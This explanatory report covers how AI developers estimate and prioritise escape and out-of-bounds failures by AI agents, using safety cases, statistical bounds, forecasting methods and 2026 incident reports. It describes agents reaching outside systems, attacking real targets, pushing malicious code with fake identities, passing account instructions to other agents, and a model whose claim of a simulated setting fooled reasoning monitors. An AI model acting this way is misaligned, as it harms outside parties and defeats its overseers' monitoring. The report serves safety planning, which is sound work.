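A design rule removes the conditions that make a class of failures possible. In November 2026 OpenAI said it believed the responsible approach was to train frontier models with no live internet access. If the rule holds, a model can't reach an outside company from a training run, regardless of its capabilities or goals. The rule still needs testing, because settings can be wrong. The model that reached the chatbot in September exploited a configuration mistake.

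No developer has followed such a rule for AI agents long enough to measure its effect over several years. Google has done so for a class of software flaws in Android, its phone operating system. Programs in C and C++ can read or write memory they should not touch, and attackers exploit these mistakes, as they did in the Internet Explorer attacks. A memory-safe language such as Rust or Kotlin prevents nearly all of them. Google (2024) recounts that the industry first patched such flaws one by one, then added protections that made them harder to exploit, then built tools to search for them. All of this helped, but the costs kept recurring. Around 2019 the Android team began to prioritise memory-safe languages for new code.

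| Year | Memory-safety flaws as a share of Android vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% |
| 2020 and 2021 | above 70% |
| 2022 and 2023 | below 70% |
| 2024 | 24% |
| 2025 | below 20% |

The 2025 figure comes from *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) and was nearly final when Google published it that November. The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, apart from a slight rise in 2023, so their share did not fall merely because other kinds of flaw became more common. Google was also making its old code safer during these years, so the new languages may not account for the whole decline.

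Google did not have to rewrite the old code, because flaws in unchanged code become rarer as people find and fix them. If flaw lifetimes follow an exponential distribution with an average of λ years, the share remaining after *t* years is e^(−*t*/λ). With an average of 2.5 years, the figure Google used in a simulation, new code has e², or about 7.4, times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. An outside study of open-source software found longer lifetimes, which give a factor of 3.4. Most flaws are therefore in recent code, and a rule for new code stops the main source of them. In the simulation, flaws fell sharply even while the total amount of unsafe code was still growing.

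The rule has exceptions. About 4 percent of Android's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things the language otherwise forbids. One such block nearly gave Android its first Rust memory-safety vulnerability. Google fixed it before public release, and an older protection in Android's memory system would have made it unexploitable anyway. Vander Stoep compares that one flaw in roughly 5 million lines of Rust with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++, and estimates a more than thousandfold reduction. One case is limited evidence for an estimate, and young code may have flaws that nobody has found. But even if there were five, the rate would be one per million lines, a thousand times lower than for C and C++.

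An AI team should be careful about applying the argument that code gets safer with age to its test environments. Old environments get safer only if people keep finding and closing their gaps, and each new model may be able to use gaps that earlier models could not. A containment standard that exempted old environments would leave out some of those whose containment is most doubtful.

### Safety cases

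A safety case is the most flexible form, since the developer argues from whatever evidence suits the system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. For the escaped agent, the scope might be one version of the model in one environment, and the objective might be a stated maximum chance that the agent reaches an outside system. The team could argue that the environment can contain agents of this ability, and that if it fails, someone will stop the run before the agent reaches anyone else's machine. The evidence would include the 3,000 attempts and the replayed incident. A new model version falls outside the scope, so the team would have to make the case again.

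A company's framework applies to all its frontier models, while a safety case concerns one system. According to Buhl and colleagues, a safety case also has to explain why following the framework keeps risk acceptable. Their illustrative case treats risk as unacceptable if a system has at least a one in 10 million chance each year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. No practical number of test runs could demonstrate a rate that low. They instead sketch an argument that the model lacks the abilities such an event would require, with a buffer for a year of improvements in how people use it. Critics worry that safety cases can create false assurance. Most practitioners consider them effective, but there is little direct evidence of how well they work.

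On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

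The technical part of the case covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment training, developers should review the training data, avoid rewarding models that cheat, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. The journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets out the rules for people, which are more unusual:

- Another team member writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the case, and the training team has to answer it.
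- Senior reviewers, including the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run.
- The senior leaders responsible for the run answer for the safety case and any incident response in their performance reviews.
- Internal oversight bodies can see the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.
- A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, and there is a plan for pausing every affected run if a new problem undermines the case.

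After a serious incident, researchers should look for the cause in training, warn affected outsiders quickly and publish their conclusions. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that developers should be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model, for instance to generate data or grade other models, so that they can undo its influence.

These gates are strong on paper, and the individual vetoes address the complaint that nobody knows who can order a pause. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they do not cover the customer's agent. In November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. It also signed agreements with four outside assessors that month. Thezvi's *OpenAI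 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine claims that a safety case might rest on, including that training did not reward models for working against their developers and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour.

### What a criterion costs

Fitting the criterion to each environment takes most of the design time. If a team has 40 test environments and needs a day to bring each one up to the containment standard, that alone takes eight engineer-weeks, compared with a day or two to block the package server. OpenAI found that meeting its higher standards for research environments took substantial engineering work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

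A category-level criterion needs continual upkeep. Someone has to revise the approved list, repeat the escape attempts with each stronger model, and renew safety cases that have gone out of scope. The upkeep also takes computing power. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing used for the model runs it monitored.

False alarms interrupt safe work. OpenAI expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one run in 10,000 and a developer makes 100,000 runs a day. If each of the ten false alarms took half an hour to check, they would use five hours of skilled staff time a day. A less sensitive monitor would save some of that time but miss more escapes.

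Delayed work can be the largest drawback of building a criterion. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Many other workloads stayed paused until engineers could move them to upgraded environments. Teams can reduce the delay by building a criterion before they urgently need it. The Android rule eventually saved time. Rust changes spent about 25 percent less time in review than C++ changes, and engineers rolled back medium and large ones about a quarter as often. Google reported these results six years after the shift began.

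## Estimating the likelihood and severity of seen and unseen failures

Whether a containment standard is worth eight engineer-weeks depends on how much harm it prevents. The usual measure is expected loss, the rate at which a failure occurs multiplied by its severity. If agents escape through the package server twice a month, and each escape costs one engineer-week to investigate and put right, the expected loss is two engineer-weeks a month. For a failure class, the team adds up the products for every member:

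expected loss = r₁s₁ + r₂s₂ + r₃s₃ + …

Here *r* is the rate of each failure and *s* is its average severity. Residual risk is the expected loss that remains after a fix or criterion is in place.

The expected loss includes failures that nobody has seen, and they can make up most of it. Suppose all the other escape routes together have a 1 percent chance each month of causing a breach that would take up 300 engineer-weeks. They add three engineer-weeks a month to the expected loss, more than the known route does, but the team would wait more than eight years on average to see such a breach.

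### What one incident reveals about its class

A team can estimate quite well how often an incident would recur, because it can rerun the incident. If it puts the same agent in the same environment 100 times and 30 runs end in an escape, the true rate is probably between 21 and 40 percent.

A single incident can be misleading without reruns. In one 2026 incident, an Anthropic research model broke into a company's systems and stopped once it concluded that they were real. When Anthropic restarted the model from points in the record, it usually continued the attack, so the original stop may have been luck. Anthropic also simulated another incident, which involved its model Claude Mythos 5. In the simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real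 internet because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

Rerunning the package server escape provides almost no evidence about escapes through shared storage. The incident does prove that at least one escape route exists and that no existing check caught it. But other routes could be more common or much rarer, and the incidents people discover are more likely to be the frequent or conspicuous ones.

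### The bound from clean runs

A team that has seen no failures can still put an upper bound on the failure rate, *p*. The chance of *N* independent clean runs is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*N*. The team can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/*N*. For the 3,000 clean attempts in the containment example, that bound is about 1,000 failures in a million runs. The true rate may be far lower, or zero.

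Even a very low failure rate matters when a product is widely used. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day and answers one in a million harmfully, which produces one harmful answer a day on average. Ruling out a higher rate would take three million test runs without a harmful answer.

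The bound also assumes that the team notices every failure. If its monitor catches only half, the limit doubles to 6/*N*. Monitors do miss serious failures. Anthropic found that new monitors reading a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that its surroundings were simulated.

A further assumption is that future runs will resemble the clean ones. Asking each question only once can make a chatbot look much safer than it is. Angell and colleagues tested five small models, including Llama-3.1-8B, on 313 harmful questions. Llama's single most likely response was harmful for 1.6 percent of the questions. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent.

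### The chance that the next incident is new

Once a team has a collection of incidents, it can use the Good–Turing estimate to judge how much of the class it has yet to see. The team sorts the incidents by type and counts the types that have occurred exactly once. The chance that the next incident will be of a new type is roughly that count divided by the total number of incidents. For example, if 24 of 200 incidents are the only one of their type, the chance is about 24/200, or 12 percent.

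This is because an incident removed at random from the 200 stands in for the next one to arrive. In 24 of the 200 possible removals, the incident's type doesn't appear among the other 199.

Suppose the 200 incidents came in one year, and a safety team fixed every type it had seen so well that none recurred. By this estimate, the team should still expect about 24 incidents the following year, all of new types. It won't know what they will be or how much harm they will do, because the estimate covers only their share of the total.

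The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a type. It approaches 100 percent if the team files incidents by the exact address an agent reached, since nearly every one is unique, and it is zero if the team files them all under "escape". A sensible rule is to give two incidents the same type if one incident fix would have stopped both. The team should also count a burst of linked events once. If 100 agents copy one another through the same gap, recording 100 incidents inflates the total and makes the unseen share look smaller.

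### Forecasting rare behaviour from test results

The 3/*N* bound and the Good–Turing estimate record only whether a failure happened, and ignore how close the other runs came. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use that information to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a test. Their starting point is that a model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that looks safe may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. They call this chance its elicitation probability. The method has four steps:

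1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p* and spreads out the tiny values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log *S* = *a*ψ + *b*, where *S* is the fraction of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the point where *S* = 1/*n*. This gives ψ = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, the forecast for the highest score among *n* queries.

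The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of very large and very small observations. Under fairly general conditions, the extremes of a distribution tend toward one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel, whose tail is straight on this scale.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and on a straight line it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries.

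| Number of queries | Riskiest query's chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |

A test of 1,000 queries, each asked once, would almost certainly find no failures. But 100,000 queries after release would probably include one that worked for an attacker after a few dozen tries.

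To check the method, Jones and colleagues tested several Claude models on large sets of generated queries seeking instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test and deployment sizes, 72 percent were that close. The average error across that range was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very poor. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. The straight-line forecast was too low 34 percent of the time and the simpler one 72 percent. This difference matters because a forecast that is too low makes a model seem safer than it is.

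Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence. That chance is quick to compute, but it leaves out the many other ways a model could word the same instructions. The researchers also never forecast beyond a thousand times the scale of their test, and they drew the test and deployment queries from the same source.

Later work has made these measurements possible with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues adjust a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, sample from it, and then correct for the change. If the unsafe version gives a harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling from the original model, and 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The method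 requires access to the model's internals and an automated judge that can recognise harm.

The same researchers found that small changes in wording can greatly change the risk of a harmful answer. They had another model rephrase each harmful question 25 times without trying to trick the model under test. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rephrasing raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19 percent. A team that fixes the response to one wording therefore learns little about how the model will respond to another. But estimates for a sample of the rephrased questions predicted the worst risk among the rest.

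Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a more serious weakness in the forecasting method when they applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic. They scored each prompt by the chance that the response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, the true figure was about 60 times the forecast.

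One reason is that a test can lack a rare kind of input. In another of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32 percent of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The line fitted to the ordinary prompts then gave no information about the worst ones. This may also explain why the earlier forecasts did better, since Jones and colleagues generated their queries for each substance from a single set of instructions, while real users make many kinds of requests.

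Schwarzer and Niekum argue that no forecaster can overcome this if the common inputs carry little information about the rare ones. Instead of improving the forecaster, they trained the model so that its worst scores fell closer to the line. This cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold in a game where the model had to keep a password secret. They warn that a model can learn to lower its score without becoming safer, and the models they trained had at most 8 billion parameters. Nobody in these three projects tested the forecasts on an agent that works for hours with real tools, as the escaped agent did.

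### Adams's study of faults in IBM software

Even when a team knows about a fault, whether it is worth fixing depends on how often it causes problems. Edward Adams studied this at IBM in *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984). Customers could install every available fix in advance or install a fix only after they had met the problem, which Adams called preventive and corrective service. He used records of faults in nine widely used products to estimate how often each fault would cause a problem in ordinary use.

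About a third of the faults would each cause a problem roughly once in 5,000 years of running time, while about 2 percent would each do so at least once every five years. In a product with 100 faults, the 33 at the 5,000-year rate would together cause one problem in about 150 years. Two faults at the five-year rate would together cause one every two and a half years, which is about 60 times as many problems.

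Most of the benefit of preventive service therefore came from removing a small number of high-rate faults, which users tended to find early. Installing the remaining fixes took effort, and some contained design errors that caused new problems. Adams concluded that, for most faults found after the code had been in use for hundreds of months, the typical customer would do better to wait for the problem to appear.

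Adams's warning about rare faults applies to AI too, because retraining and filters can also cause new problems. But he measured the benefit of a fix by the number of problems it prevented, so a fault that would cause one disaster counted no more than one that would cause a single restart. He also took the point of view of a customer, while a developer is responsible for every customer's machines. A fault that appears once in 5,000 years on one machine appears, on average, twice a year across 10,000 machines. His rates also describe ordinary use, and an agent searching for a way out may find within hours a gap that ordinary use would seldom expose.

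Adams's comparison also included nothing like a category-level criterion. Customers chose whether to install fixes for known faults, and each fix for a rare fault brought a tiny benefit. A rule such as Android's preference for memory-safe languages can prevent thousands of rare faults at once, including ones nobody has found.

### Two rates from 2026

Two organisations published counts of AI agents going out of bounds in the summer of 2026, and the rates they imply differ by a factor of about 1,900. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six such runs among the 141,006 reviewed. The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reports ten in 122.

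| | Anthropic's review | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with unauthorised action against real targets | 6 of 141,006 | 10 of 122 |
| Rate | 0.004% | 8.2% |
| Runs included | Past runs, from many tests, in which a model could have obtained internet access | Runs of one hacking challenge by seven models |
| Internet access | Open by mistake in the affected runs, and the model was told it had none | Open on purpose |
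| Safeguards against hacking | Off in the affected runs | Off |

The gap mostly reflects how often agents had both the opportunity and a reason to go out of bounds, so it is weak evidence of which organisation's models or tests were more dangerous. Every AISI agent had internet access and a hard hacking task. According to OpenAI, whose model GPT-5.6 Sol was among those tested, the instructions named the networks the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. Anthropic's total covered many different tests, and a run in which the agent never finds an open connection still counts towards that total, even though it doesn't test the agent in the same way.

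The choice of runs to include can change the rate more than the agents' behaviour does. Anthropic later found that its first search had missed some runs with internet access. These contained a fourth incident, which raised the number of affected runs from six to seven. It then searched about 481 million records, including many from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no further case as severe. Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million, compared with one in 23,500 for the first count. AISI's figure would shrink in the same way. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had scanned around 40,000 past test records for similar behaviour, and ten in 40,000 is one in 4,000.

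AISI's total also combines very different models. Mythos 5 showed the behaviour in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The other five models did not show it in any of their 44 runs, though by the 3/*N* rule their combined rate could still be as high as 7 percent. The runs were not independent either, because one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The usual margin of error for ten in 122, about 4 to 15 percent, is therefore too narrow.

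Neither figure measures how often such behaviour occurs in deployment. Most customers don't ask an agent to break into anything, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour it found in its first three incidents. These differences suggest lower rates in ordinary use. But customers run agents far more often than testers do and in settings that no test has copied, and some customers intend harm. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is outside its tests.

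To estimate how often a model fails in deployment, a developer would need a reliable way to spot failures and a representative sample of real use of the released model with its safeguards in place. Anthropic says that building tests that represent how a model behaves in deployment is an open research problem. The AISI tests are more useful for comparing models on the same task, and Anthropic's search is more useful for showing that past tests contained breaches nobody had noticed.

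### Severity

An average severity can be as misleading as a pooled rate. Many kinds of loss have a heavy tail, meaning that rare events account for a large share of the total. Suppose the chance that an incident's loss exceeds *x* times the smallest possible loss is *x* to the power −1.1. The median loss is then less than twice the minimum, but half of the expected loss comes from the one incident in 2,000 that is at least 1,000 times as bad as the minimum. A team with 200 incidents on record has about a 90 percent chance of having seen no incident that severe, so its average would probably be far too low. Nobody knows whether harm from AI follows this curve, and a record of mild incidents can't rule it out.

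Even a small failure rate may mean a large expected loss. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the true rate could still be one in 1,000. If a failure could lose 10,000 engineer-weeks of work, the expected loss could be ten engineer-weeks per run.

Recorded losses also depend on luck, so a team that scores failures by actual harm can give a serious attempt a severity of zero. In the most serious AISI case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval. A project maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but it judged each event by the harm it could have caused, and says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

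Some harm is irreversible. For example, a company can't make stolen medical records private again the way it can replace a stolen password. Expected loss treats 1,000 losses of one unit as equal to one loss of 1,000 units, which is reasonable if the developer can absorb either and compensate the people affected. It is a poor guide if the large loss involves deaths or destroys the organisation that would have learned from it. For such harms, teams can set a maximum acceptable probability as well as estimating expected loss, as Buhl and colleagues did in their illustrative safety case.

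### What changes with a more capable model

All these estimates assume that the future will resemble the period when the team collected its data. AISI had allowed internet access in its hacking tests because it judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and it acknowledges that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. A new model can also be safer than the last, as the simulated incident suggested, so a team can't simply add a margin to the old rate.

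| Estimate | How it fails when the model changes |
|---|---|
| Rerun of an incident | The rate applies to the old model, and the new one may use the same gap more or less often |
| 3/*N* bound | Clean runs by the old model no longer count towards *N* |
| Good–Turing | New abilities make new types of failure possible, so the unseen share is too low |
| Forecast from the highest test scores | The new model has different scores, and people use it for tasks that the test did not include |
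| Average severity | An agent that can do more can also cause larger losses than any on record |

If 2,900 of a team's 3,000 clean runs came from the old model, the upper bound on the new model's failure rate is 3 percent, not the 0.1 percent calculated from all 3,000. The team can restore the lower bound by repeating the runs on the new model, and it can also rerun old incidents and refit the forecast. Updating the Good–Turing estimate takes longer because the team has to wait for the new model's incidents. The team also can't safely test for the largest losses by letting them happen. For failures that are both unseen and severe, it has to rely on judgement about what the model can do and what would stop it.

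## Dividing a fixed amount of engineering time

To choose between two pieces of work, a team needs to estimate how much expected loss each would avoid and how long each would take. A fix that avoids 16 units of loss a year but takes eight engineer-weeks avoids only two units per engineer-week, so a one-week fix that avoids four units a year is a better use of time. The basic rule is to pick the option that avoids the most loss per year for each engineer-week, recalculate for the options that remain, and pick again until the time runs out.

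Recalculating the scores after each choice matters because fixes and criteria prevent some of the same incidents. Once a team has blocked the package server, a containment standard has fewer escapes left to prevent, so adding it reduces the expected loss by less. If *L* is the expected yearly loss given the work already chosen, and *L*′ is the loss after adding an option that takes *c* engineer-weeks, the option's score is (*L* − *L*′)/*c*.

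Many organisations score risks rather than the work that would reduce them. Cox (2012), in *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, notes that many commercial risk management products use formulas such as probability times impact. Such a score ranks problems by size, but it leaves out how long each one takes to deal with and how much of it other work would remove anyway. Adding the time to the score still doesn't account for this overlap if the team draws up its list once and works down it. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, points out that when activities bring uncertain but correlated reductions in risk, working down a priority list is inconsistent with choosing the set that reduces risk most. The reductions from a block on the package server and from a containment standard are correlated because both are small if agents seldom try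 to get out.

### An invented example

Suppose a team has 50 engineer-weeks and four options. Every number here is invented, and severity is in arbitrary units. Fixes A and B each close one known gap in the same failure class. Fix C deals with a minor failure outside the class. The fourth option is a criterion that covers the whole class, including unseen failures that occur once every two years on average and have a severity of 200 units each. The criterion halves whatever loss remains from the unseen failures and the gaps that A and B address, and the team can't build only part of it.

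| Option | Failures a year × severity | Yearly loss | Share avoided | Loss avoided | Engineer-weeks | Avoided per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix A | 4 × 10 | 40 | 90% | 36 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Fix B | 1 × 20 | 20 | 80% | 16 | 8 | 2.0 |
| Fix C | 2 × 2 | 4 | 95% | 3.8 | 5 | 0.76 |
| Criterion | A and B as above, plus 0.5 × 200 | 160 | 50% | 80 | 40 | 2.0 |

The rule then runs as follows:

1. Fix A has the highest score, so the team does it first. It takes six weeks and cuts the loss from that gap from 40 units to 4.
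2. The team recalculates. B and C score the same as before. The criterion now has 4 + 20 + 100 = 124 units to work on, so it would avoid 62, or 1.55 per engineer-week.
3. B scores 2.0 and beats the criterion. The team has now spent 14 weeks and has 36 left, which is too few for the criterion.
4. Only C still fits. The three fixes together avoid 36 + 16 + 3.8 = 55.8 units a year, and 31 weeks go unused.

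The team would have done much better to skip B. Together, fix A and the criterion take 46 weeks and avoid 36 + 62 = 98 units. The table compares doing all three fixes with every plan that includes the criterion and fits within 50 weeks. Its last column shows the totals if unseen failures are ten times rarer.

| Plan | Engineer-weeks | Avoided, one unseen failure in 2 years | Avoided, one in 20 years |
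|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 19 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| Criterion alone | 40 | 80 | 35 |
| Criterion and C | 45 | 83.8 | 38.8 |
| Criterion and B | 48 | 88 | 43 |
| Criterion and A | 46 | 98 | 53 |

Mathematicians call this a knapsack problem, after packing a bag that can hold only so much weight, and the rule's weakness is well known. *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization* (2026) explains that a small item with a slightly better ratio can take up the room a valuable item needed, and the result can be arbitrarily bad. *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026) describes the classic remedy, which is to compare the rule's choices with the best single option and take the better of the two. In the example, that is the criterion alone, at 80 units. This method always yields at least about 43 percent of the best possible total,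 as long as options may overlap but never reinforce one another.

At each stage of the rule's choices, a stronger repair finds the one extra option that would add most and still fit, then keeps the best combination found. *"Bring Your Own Greedy"+Max* (2019) proves that this always reaches at least half of the best total. Here it finds the best plan, because after step 1 the criterion still fits and adds more than anything else. But a team with four options has only 16 combinations and can check them all. Even 20 options make only about a million combinations, which a computer can check quickly. Getting the numbers in the table right is much harder than finding the best combination.

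### Where the choice flips

If unseen failures are ten times rarer, the three fixes come out slightly ahead, at 55.8 units to 53. To find the point where the plans are equal, let *u* be the number of unseen failures a year:

36 + (4 + 20 + 200*u*)/2 = 55.8

This simplifies to 48 + 100*u* = 55.8, so *u* = 0.078, or about one unseen failure in 13 years. Few teams can estimate such a rate directly. A team would need about 38 years without an unseen failure to be 95 percent confident, by the rule of three from the previous section, that the true rate was below the break-even point.

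The team can still make a reasonable choice, because one possible mistake is much larger than the other. Suppose it doesn't know whether unseen failures occur once in two years or once in 20. If it builds the criterion and the lower rate is correct, it gives up 2.8 units a year. If it does the three fixes and the higher rate is correct, it gives up 42.2. The criterion is therefore the better bet if the higher rate has at least a 6 percent chance of being correct (2.8 / (2.8 + 42.2)). This choice also doesn't require the criterion to halve the loss. At the original rate of unseen failures, the criterion and A would beat the three fixes even if the criterion stopped only 16 percent of the remaining loss in its class.

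This reasoning assumes that unspent time is worthless. The three fixes leave 31 weeks free, while the criterion and fix A leave four. If the team has other work as good as fix C, at 0.76 units a week, the 27 extra weeks are worth about 20.5 units. The break-even rate is then roughly one unseen failure every three and a half years, and the higher rate must have a 52 percent chance of being right, instead of 6 percent, to justify the criterion. At the original rate, the criterion is still the better choice. But a team with a long queue of useful small fixes should demand better evidence before committing to a large criterion than a team whose next-best fix is trivial.

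### What the sum leaves out

The totals are yearly rates that apply once all the work is finished, so they don't show which job to do first. Suppose a team of eight can split either job evenly, so that fix A takes three-quarters of a week and the criterion takes five weeks. Doing A first avoids 36 units a year during the five weeks spent on the criterion, or about 3.5 units. Doing the criterion first avoids 80 units a year during the three-quarters of a week spent on A, or about 1.2 units. A should therefore come first, which is also the order given by the score per engineer-week, even though that score selected the wrong set of work.

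Judging an open gap by its yearly average can greatly understate its urgency. Fix A deals with four failures a year, but an agent that has found the gap may post instructions where other agents can read them, as one did in AISI's tests. If failures then occurred weekly until somebody closed the gap, postponing A until after the criterion would let through about five failures, at 10 units each. In that case, a narrow block on the first day is worthwhile even if the criterion makes it redundant a month later.

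Fixes may also expire. Suppose a new model arrives halfway through the year and all three fixes stop working, but the criterion keeps working. The fixes then avoid only 27.9 units over the year. The criterion and A avoid 39 units even if no unseen failure occurs, because the criterion continues to halve the losses from the known gaps. So there is no break-even point, and the criterion is the better choice at any rate of unseen failures. If the criterion stops working too, every total halves and the ranking is the same as if the model had not changed. How well each kind of work survives a change of model can therefore matter more than the rate of unseen failures.

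Checking the criterion's false alarms also takes engineering time. The plan with A leaves four spare engineer-weeks, or 160 hours. Spread over a year, that is about 26 minutes a day, not enough to check one false alarm a day at half an hour each. For the monitor described earlier, with ten false alarms a day, checking would take about 46 engineer-weeks a year, more than the criterion took to build. A team should add the expected checking time to the criterion's build time before comparing it with other work. Fixes can also take up time later, though less of it, for example when a filter blocks legitimate work and someone has to answer the complaints.

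The team can also learn about the rest of the class from a fix. A, C and the criterion together need 51 weeks, one more than the team has. If the investigation behind A saves one week of work on the criterion, all three fit and the total rises to 101.8 units. The investigation may also change the estimate of unseen failures. If the gap came from copied settings, the team has reason to think that other environments share it, while a gap that came from a one-off experiment suggests a smaller class. Both leading plans begin with A, so the team loses no time by finishing it before choosing between B and the criterion.

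### Waiting to see which weakness attackers use

If a team can learn so much from one fix, it might do better to reserve most of its capacity for areas where incidents occur. Two models from computer security give conditions under which this strategy is rational.

*The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) models a defender with an asset worth $1 million and 25 possible threats to it. The defender knows what each defence costs but can only estimate what each attack would cost the attacker. The estimates start at $15,000 for the easiest attack and rise by $1,000 for each successive one. The true costs scatter around these estimates with standard deviation σ, which measures how uncertain the defender is. In each round the defender chooses its defences. The attacker, who knows the true costs, then uses the cheapest undefended route if the attack costs less than the $25,000 it would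 gain. The defender sees which route the attacker used and can block it in the next round.

With no uncertainty, the defender blocks the 11 attacks that cost between $15,000 and $25,000, and the attacker gives up. The table compares a defender who must choose all its defences at the start with one who can add more after each attack. The return is the loss avoided minus the security spending, as a percentage of that spending.

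| | σ = 0 | σ = 1 | σ = 4 | σ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chance to invest: defences | 11 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| One chance to invest: rounds with an attack | 0% | 2.4% | 100% | 100% |
| One chance to invest: return | 51.5% | 31.2% | none | none |
| Repeated chances: defences at the start | 11 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Repeated chances: rounds with an attack | 0% | 6.1% | 15.7% | 32.7% |
| Repeated chances: return | 51.5% | 52.8% | 35.2% | 18.9% |

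A defender with only one chance to invest buys an extra defence when it is slightly uncertain, in case its ranking is wrong. With more uncertainty it can't tell where to spend, so it buys nothing and the attacker gets through in every round. A defender with repeated chances starts with fewer defences and adds more where attacks show they are needed. At σ = 1 it suffers more than twice as many attacks but earns a much better return, because it avoids paying to block routes that nobody would have used. Each attack costs it 2.5 percent of the asset but shows it where the weakest point is.

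Böhme and Moore illustrate the pattern with British payment cards. When banks replaced signatures with chips and PINs, fraud in shops fell as expected, but the banks had not foreseen how quickly criminals would switch to cash machines abroad and purchases made without the card present. Many banks then began issuing devices that check PINs for online payments. An agent that tries shared storage after finding a package server blocked is similarly switching to another route.

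Even the most uncertain defender in the table starts with three defences, so the result doesn't favour pure reaction. If defences require a large outlay that the defender can't recover, the defender does better by building more of them at the start, at least when uncertainty is moderate. Böhme and Moore count only the defender's own costs, and they accept that public policy may have to correct for harm to others.

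The defender can also learn before an attack. *The Days Before Zero Day* (Heitzenrater, Böhme and Simpson, 2016) adds design reviews and tests before release to the same model. These reduce the defender's uncertainty and also remove weaknesses, which makes the remaining attacks more expensive. Without reviews or tests, a very uncertain defender earned a return of 25.1 percent. One review and one test raised the return to 34.5 percent, and the best reported combination, eight reviews and 24 tests, raised it to 44.6 percent. With 25 reviews and 25 tests, it fell to 42.6 percent. By comparison, a defender who did no reviews or tests but knew the cost of every attack exactly earned 33.5 percent.

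The amounts depend on assumed costs and success rates. Heitzenrater and colleagues also assume that every fix is correct, though not all of the Internet Explorer patches were, and that the software has a single installation. They expect early work to look better with many installations, since the developer does it once and every installation benefits. AI models fit the many-installation case, because customers run a great many copies of each one.

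### Learning from each attack

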